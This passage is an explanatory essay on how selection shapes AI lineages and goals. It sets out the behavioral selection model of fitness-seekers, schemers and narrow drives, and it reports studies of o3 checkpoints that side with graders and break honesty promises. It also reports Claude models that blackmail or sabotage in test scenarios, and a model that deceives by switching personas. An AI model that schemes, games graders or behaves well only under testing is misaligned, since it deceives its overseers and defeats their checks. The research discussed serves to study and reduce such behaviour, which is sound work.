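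Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing the model itself for abilities or deception. MLS2 would not provide such a threshold, because it can occur in either scenario. Population-based training, for example, meets the definition of MLS2 and is entirely under a program's control.

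### Planned successors

Calling AI development a form of breeding may overstate the role of selection. A breeder has to work with whatever variation the animals supply, but a developer can decide in advance that the next model will be larger, learn from cleaner data and refuse dangerous requests more often. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich make a version of this objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which populations can be more or less typical examples of Darwinian evolution. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that a process becomes a less typical example the more intelligent agents direct it. They compare AI to domesticated animals, which people select for traits such as docility.

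Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that the comparison is too reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers mostly select for traits that don't affect their control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what allows people to control animals. They also point out that openly published models have many selectors. A company may choose a docile model, but a social media platform may then adapt it to hold people's attention, and a criminal may adapt it for attacks.

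Boudry still counts these as breeders, some of them bad ones. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and often without meaning to. Having many breeders with different aims might even make models less likely to all evolve in the same selfish direction. Boudry adds that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. But chess programs only choose moves on a board, so they offer little evidence about systems that can write and run their own code.

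Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in charge. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests, and a limited number of tests will miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which language models broke into computers and installed copies of themselves on them. They grant that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible. For that, the copies would also need to differ in heritable ways.

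This argument is mostly about danger, and both sides agree that Lewontin's minimal conditions can hold when people do the choosing. Planning doesn't prevent MLS2, any more than a farmer's plan for a herd prevents selection among cows. The definition doesn't require variation to be random either. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that announced the work on evolvable AI, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for useful mutations, which would make their evolution faster.

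The objection is stronger as a claim about how much selection explains. In the earlier example, planned improvements added 15 points to every successor and selection added 4. If most progress between generations comes from such improvements, that progress belongs to the transmission term, and MLS2 explains little of what the models become. Some successors also inherit hardly anything directly from their predecessors. When a company trains a new model from random weights, the old one may contribute only some training text, while the data, the code and the staff's experience carry over separately. It then makes more sense to say that the company has learned than that the model has reproduced. A series of such models, each replacing the last, is not an example of either kind of multilevel selection.

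### When would AI become part of a new individual?

Rainey, one of the biologists who worked on the bacterial mats, reaches a similar conclusion about today's systems in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), which describes them as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update a language model, so it keeps its improvements and changes over time, but it doesn't reproduce independently. This description fits a company that maintains one main model better than it fits the families on Hugging Face, where a single parent may have many descendants at once. Those descendants depend on people to make them, but dependence alone doesn't rule out reproduction, since viruses need a host to copy themselves and still evolve.

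Rainey mainly asks whether people and AI could together become a new kind of individual, as separate cells once became animals. The combination would have to meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit, making it a collective whose particles are people and AI systems. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new component itself instead of joining with an outside partner.

Persistent systems like today's would not meet those conditions, though they could change which people have the most children. Rainey sees two ways of going further. AI systems might evolve as lineages of their own and then form lasting partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their host cells. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. In Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the parents' devices simply copy their algorithms to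 the child's device. This counts as heredity because a dependable rule, perhaps enforced by law or custom, ensures that children receive systems derived from their own parents' systems. Such a rule would be a form of ecological scaffolding, like the reeds that made the microbial mats reproduce.

Businesses are also possible collectives. They vary and compete, but they rarely found new businesses that resemble them, partly because much of what makes a company work is in its staff's heads. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a portable AI system held all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new people and run a similar company. Companies that produced the most faithful descendants would become more common, which would be MLS2 among businesses. This would also put pressure on staff, because a company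 that depends on its AI system for heredity would tend to keep the people who follow the system's routines.

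## At which level would an AI system's goals form?

When people say that an AI system has a goal, they may mean one of three things. A circuit may have a narrow drive, such as closing every bracket the model opens in code, which has no effect where there are no brackets. A whole model may have a goal, such as getting a high score, which would lead it to act differently on different tasks for the same reason. Or a model lineage may show a trend that no model in it pursues, such as the tendency of model families on Hugging Face to drop languages other than English.

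The level at which a goal forms matters to anyone who wants to change what a system does. Removing one circuit may end a narrow drive, but a model with a general goal may find another way to reach it. A trend across a lineage may continue regardless of what happens to any single model, because the trend depends on which models people adapt and how.

### What counts as a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goals objectively. Under one definition they examine, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze counts as seeking cheese, and one that wanders at random does not. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good and the definition doesn't distinguish searching from wandering. A mouse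 would also take the same path to the cheese whether it wanted that piece, any cheese or just to stop feeling hungry.

Researchers can train a program to recognise goals from a network's internal activity, but they first need examples of systems with goals, and choosing those examples still requires a definition of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goals shows only how well a particular description fits a system.

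Some descriptions still predict more than others when circumstances change. If someone moves the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will change its route, while a mouse with a habit of turning left won't. The most useful experiments on AI goals also change the circumstances and check whether the system's behavior changes.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025 by the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, gives a general account of how motivations arise. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that affects what the model does. A pattern has influence in the same sense as a circuit, and it gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen the pattern.

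Some patterns are motivations, which make the model more likely to take actions it predicts will bring about a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and don't claim that a network contains anything resembling a desire.

The main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, another AI that grades the work. A motivation is fit to the extent that the actions it would cause increase its influence on the agent. Suppose the agent wants a large number to appear in the training log. This motivation will usually gain influence, because passing more tests raises both the logged number and the real reward. But if the agent learns to edit the log without affecting the real reward, editing it won't give the motivation any more influence.

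The motivation that developers intend may not be the fittest. Suppose one of a task's ten tests is mistaken, and the reward model gives up to five points, including one for comments that only look impressive. An agent that just wants to write good code earns 9 + 4, or 13. Three other types could earn all 15:

- A fitness-seeker aims at reward, or at something else close to the cause of its selection, as an end in itself.
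- A schemer aims at something it could achieve later if training and developers keep it, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to that.
- A mixture of narrow motivations might combine a drive to pass every test with a drive to impress graders, each active only in some situations. (Mallen and Shlegeris call this a "kludge".)

The three types behave alike in training but may differ afterwards. A fitness-seeker will probably keep following whatever incentives it encounters, while a schemer will look for ways to gain power. A mixture's behavior depends on which drives it contains, and it may carry on as it did in training.

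Which type develops depends on both its fitness and how likely it was at the start. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis needs initial plausibility as well as support from the evidence. Suppose the intended motivation starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training multiplies the odds in favour of reward-seeking by 20. The intended motivation is still five times as likely at the end.

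Many things affect the starting odds. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, has a lasting effect on behaviour. During reinforcement learning, many models probably never try certain tricks that would have earned more reward. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since a network may need fewer weights to represent one general goal than many separate drives. There are also far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme.

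Speed, by contrast, favors goals that take less reasoning to act on. A schemer has to work out how earning reward serves its distant goal. A fitness-seeker can skip that step, and a narrow habit needs even less reasoning. If a schemer does nothing in training except earn reward, its original goal may fade from disuse, leaving a fitness-seeker.

### One general goal or many narrow drives?

A mixture of narrow drives does worst on new kinds of tasks, because it has no suitable drive for them yet. If thinking about reward helps on such tasks, each new kind gives training another chance to strengthen the same general motivation.

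A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system at first thinks about its reward in 1% of its attempts at each task, and that doing so raises its score by 0.5. It also learns skills specific to each task, which shrink this advantage at a rate of 5% per unit of time. These skills don't transfer between tasks, but anything that strengthens reward-seeking on one task strengthens it equally on all of them. With the plain gradient described earlier and a learning rate of 1, the number of tasks greatly affects the outcome.

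| Number of different tasks | Final share of attempts with reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

If reward-seeking starts at 1%, it takes over only when there are more than about ten tasks. With fewer, the model learns the specific skills before reward-seeking has had time to grow. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, it needs 102 tasks instead of 11 to pass 50%.

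All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumption about transfer. If the specific skills transferred just as well, the advantage of reward-seeking would disappear faster with every added task, and its share would stay at 1.1% however many tasks there were. Whether varied training favours a general goal therefore depends on what real models carry over from one task to another.

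A model's goal may also cover only part of a task. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes wanting reward for a whole episode (a set of actions that share a reward) from wanting a high return on the current action. An action's return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 after its first action and 5 after its third, and each step of delay cuts a reward's weight by a tenth. The first action's return is 1 + 0.81 × 5, or 5.05, and the third's is 5. By its third action, a model that cared only about the return on its current action would have no reason to protect the reward for its first.

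If the only reward comes at the end and delay doesn't reduce it, every action has the same return and the two kinds of model behave alike. The essay doesn't mention multilevel selection, but a single final reward seems to remove differences in return between actions, much as repression of competition reduces differences in fitness between members of a group.

### How developers' tests change the result

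Developers' pre-release tests add a second selection pressure, and Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this changes which motivations are fittest. A model that cares only about reward might accept a high reward for doing something harmful, even if it knows that developers will then retrain it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it wants developers to release it. So does an influence-seeker, a kind of fitness-seeker that will give up reward to keep its influence over the model's behaviour.

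Suppose 100 candidate models include 60 with the intended motivations, 30 reward-seekers and 10 schemers. If 95% of the first group, 20% of the reward-seekers and 80% of the schemers pass the tests, then 57, 6 and 8 remain. The tests raise the share of models with the intended motivations from 60% to about 80%, but they also raise the share of schemers among models with unintended motivations from a quarter to more than half.

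Real tests could do better or worse than this. Schemers may fail because they can't reliably tell a test from a real opportunity, or because developers can examine their reasoning. Mixtures may fail if the tests cover situations that their narrow drives don't fit. But if developers train a model on the same tests they use to judge it, they may teach it to behave well only in those tests. Redwood Research warns that training a noticeable reward-seeker this way could produce an influence-seeker or schemer that is harder to notice.

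### Can one training run give a whole model a goal?

Mallen and Shlegeris don't use the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2, so applying it to their account takes some inference. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parts, can produce narrow drives, because it strengthens whatever improves the shared score, and a mixture of narrow drives can score as well as a single goal, as it did in the coding example. This doesn't show that a whole model acquires a goal only through selection among models.

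The second half of the argument doesn't account for the score that circuits share, which already removes most of the conflict between them. Training could therefore organise many circuits around one goal without any selection between networks. People similarly acquire new goals by learning during their lives, without selection among people.

A shared score doesn't have to produce a shared goal. The parts of a car all contribute to moving it, but none of them represents the destination. A model has reward as its goal only if its beliefs about what earns reward affect what it does.

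*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) normally behaves just like one whose goal is to satisfy its users, because the grader rewards what users want. The researchers distinguished the two goals by changing the model's beliefs.

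They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents stating that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy should lean towards the style it believes the grader prefers. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other strong reason to prefer one.

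Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, or either group against an invented European law, the results changed much less over the run. So the run didn't simply make the model more obedient to any authority it had read about.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

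| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost 87% of the time before the researchers gave it any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader favoured honesty.

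The researchers also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A version trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. To check the method, they trained other versions to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please every time.

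These results support the objection. Sensitivity to the grader grew across checkpoints of a single run, so selection between rival models wasn't needed to produce it. The tendency also appeared across unrelated style choices, which would be surprising if each style had its own drive.

But reward-seeking may not be a goal of the whole model. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and most of their tests involved coding, where they expected it to be strongest. A model could aim to satisfy graders when it writes code and have a different goal in conversation. The method also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both do what they think the grader rewards. The researchers didn't look for the circuits that produce reward-seeking.

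Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted by a reader in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes suppressing the model's internal representation of being graded. This lowered its reward in training and reduced some behaviours that graders encourage, but the effects were "primarily superficial", such as changes in style, and the model didn't become noticeably more harmful. In that case at least, the model's acceptable behaviour doesn't seem to have depended on awareness of graders.

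### Narrow and broad effects of training

Developers face the question of levels whenever they train a model out of a bad behaviour. The training may change only how the model reacts to certain situations, or it may change something that affects its behaviour in every situation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In their tests, the model played an AI agent that could serve its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then gave it further training on different sets of examples. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

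| Examples used in further training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

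The advice examples were the least like the tests, because in them a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on them still affected what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude also rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour in the tests was 19%.

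Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Comparing the two models only on blackmail would have shown little difference.

In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to behave well as Claude, and otherwise acted as its pretraining text led it to expect an AI to act. They tried to change those expectations by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In the best case, this lowered its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories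 weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on similar situations seems to have produced something like a narrow drive to avoid familiar temptations. Training on advice had a broader effect, but this doesn't prove that the model acquired one general goal, because a large enough collection of narrow drives could also cover the situations in the broader check. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could look for a single internal change that improves behaviour in many unrelated situations, and test whether reversing it undoes all the improvements together.

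### Does training select a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes instead that training selects a character. A language model learns in pretraining to predict text by and about many kinds of people, and to do this well it has to represent what they are like. On this account, later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of the behavior users see.

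This helps explain some puzzling results. Researchers who trained language models to write insecure code found that the models also began expressing a desire to harm people, though the training never rewarded such remarks. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples suggest that the Assistant is a malicious character. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same code suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider malice doesn't appear.

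Evidence from inside networks also supports this. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls this kind of malice also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

The two accounts are compatible up to a point. Mallen and Shlegeris include pretraining among the factors that set the starting odds, and the persona selection model describes those odds in more detail. The accounts would conflict if reinforcement learning produced a motivation unlike that of any character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues think that much more training after pretraining could make this more likely, but they had seen no clear sign of it during 2025, when such training grew considerably.

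A character doesn't fit any of the three levels well. It probably draws on many circuits, so it is more than a narrow drive, but it is less than the whole network, which can also produce other characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the rest of the network has goals of its own. The possibilities range from an alien agent that only plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the simulated characters have goals.

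A third possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose it can play an expert whose knowledge runs to 2025 and a novice whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well, but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an expert who lies, or it could switch to the novice whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because the novice doesn't know and the expert never has to answer, but the system as a whole deceives the user.

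A developer who examined each character separately would find nothing wrong, but one who tested the complete model might notice the deception and reject the model. This suggests that selection among whole models can act on traits that none of their parts has.

However, gradient descent can also act on such traits. It created the switching in this example because it, too, responds to the complete network's output. A developer's choice adds something only if it is based on evidence that training did not use.

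An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a model's preferences can extend beyond the Assistant's words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person offers it a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the person's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The same pattern held across 50 versions of the message, including some with the two tasks swapped. The pretrained model that Sonnet 4.5 came from typically chose the two results about equally often. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect how the network writes other characters.

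### Goals about a lineage's future

A model could develop a goal about later models within a single training run, such as making sure that its successors share its values. A schemer might adopt this goal as a means to something else, or a model might pick it up from a character in fiction. Several generations of reproduction are necessary only for selection to make the goal more common, which would happen because models that have it leave more successors.

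Suppose 1% of models have a goal that gives them two successors each, while other models have one. If every successor inherits the goal, more than half the population has it after seven generations. If each successor has only an even chance of inheriting it, the failures to inherit cancel out the extra successors, and the share stays just under 1%. Selection for a goal would therefore depend on how reliably successors inherit it, which varies greatly between copying, fine-tuning and distillation.

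The trait that spreads also needn't be a goal. A charming model might leave more successors because its users ask the company for more models like it, even if the model has no goals for the future. Charm would then increase across generations of the lineage. To find out whether a model was trying to continue its line, researchers would have to change what it believed about its successors and see whether it behaved differently, much as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

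### Evolution or breeding?

Some of the best-known arguments about AI goals rest on a comparison with natural selection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans don't simply want descendants. They enjoy sex and sweet food, which used to go along with leaving descendants, and they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with similarly odd goals, whatever their developers train them to do.

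Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, prefers the comparison with animal breeding described earlier, because developers can deliberately shape training. He expects that carefully breeding humans over generations to be friendly and accept correction would probably have worked, at least for humans with roughly today's range of abilities. Dogs are an encouraging example, since most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

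Breeding has its own failures, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs bred for their looks. Selection can also leave a trait alone because the selectors can't detect it. Tigers, for example, can be bright orange because many of their prey have trouble telling orange from green. An AI could likewise have traits that no test detects. Defenders of the breeding comparison can answer that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which makes wildly strange behaviour outside the tests less likely. But a simple solution can still be wrong, as when an agent learns to run to the right because the coin was always on the right in its training levels.

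Another problem is that an AI may one day have far more power than it had during training. Breeders can see how a dog behaves in nearly all the situations it will meet, but developers can't safely test an AI in a situation where it could take control from them.

Neither evolution nor breeding describes gradient descent well, because both select among whole organisms. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, while AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. In this respect, a training run is more like a single animal's lifetime of learning than the evolution of its species. Breeding is a better comparison for what developers do afterwards, when they choose among finished models and build new ones from their favourites.

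However, Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on their analogy. The behavioral selection model also allows for a mixture of motivations within a single run that were only correlated with reward. The sweet tooth would then correspond to a drive that gradient descent strengthened because it was useful during training.

### What behavioural selection leaves out

The behavioral selection model works best when the order of events in training doesn't matter much. If an AI tries a crude form of cheating early on and training penalises it, the AI may stop cheating and never discover a subtler method that would have earned more reward. In another run with the same reward, the AI could find the subtler method first and end up with different motivations. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this path dependence somewhat plausible, and say that the behavioral selection model would be of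 little help if the path dependence were strong.

A capable model may also reflect on its motivations and change them, as people sometimes do when they notice that two of their values conflict. The new motivations might have little to do with what earned reward in training. Mallen has since written that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations, and that cultural processes are likely to explain much of them once AI systems can sustain a line of thought for long enough.

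Cultural change could begin after developers release a model. Many copies of it might share notes that each copy can read and add to. Notes that prompt the copies to repeat them would become more common, and any goals they contained could spread without any change to the model's weights. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that cultural selection helps explain why xAI's chatbot Grok took on a persona called "MechaHitler" in 2025. They caution that most discussion of such processes is still speculative.

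In one respect, notes suit the theory of multilevel selection better than circuits do, because a note can leave real copies of itself. Suppose each copy of a model kept its own collection of notes. If the copies exchanged single notes, and notes spread faster from some collections than from others, this would resemble MLS1. If people or AI systems started each new copy with a successful copy's entire collection, this would be MLS2 among collections. Goals could then form at a level other than the circuit, the model or the lineage.

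AI systems may eventually do most of the work of building their successors, and might shape the successors' motivations in fine detail. Those motivations would then depend mainly on what their designers wanted and much less on selection by behaviour.
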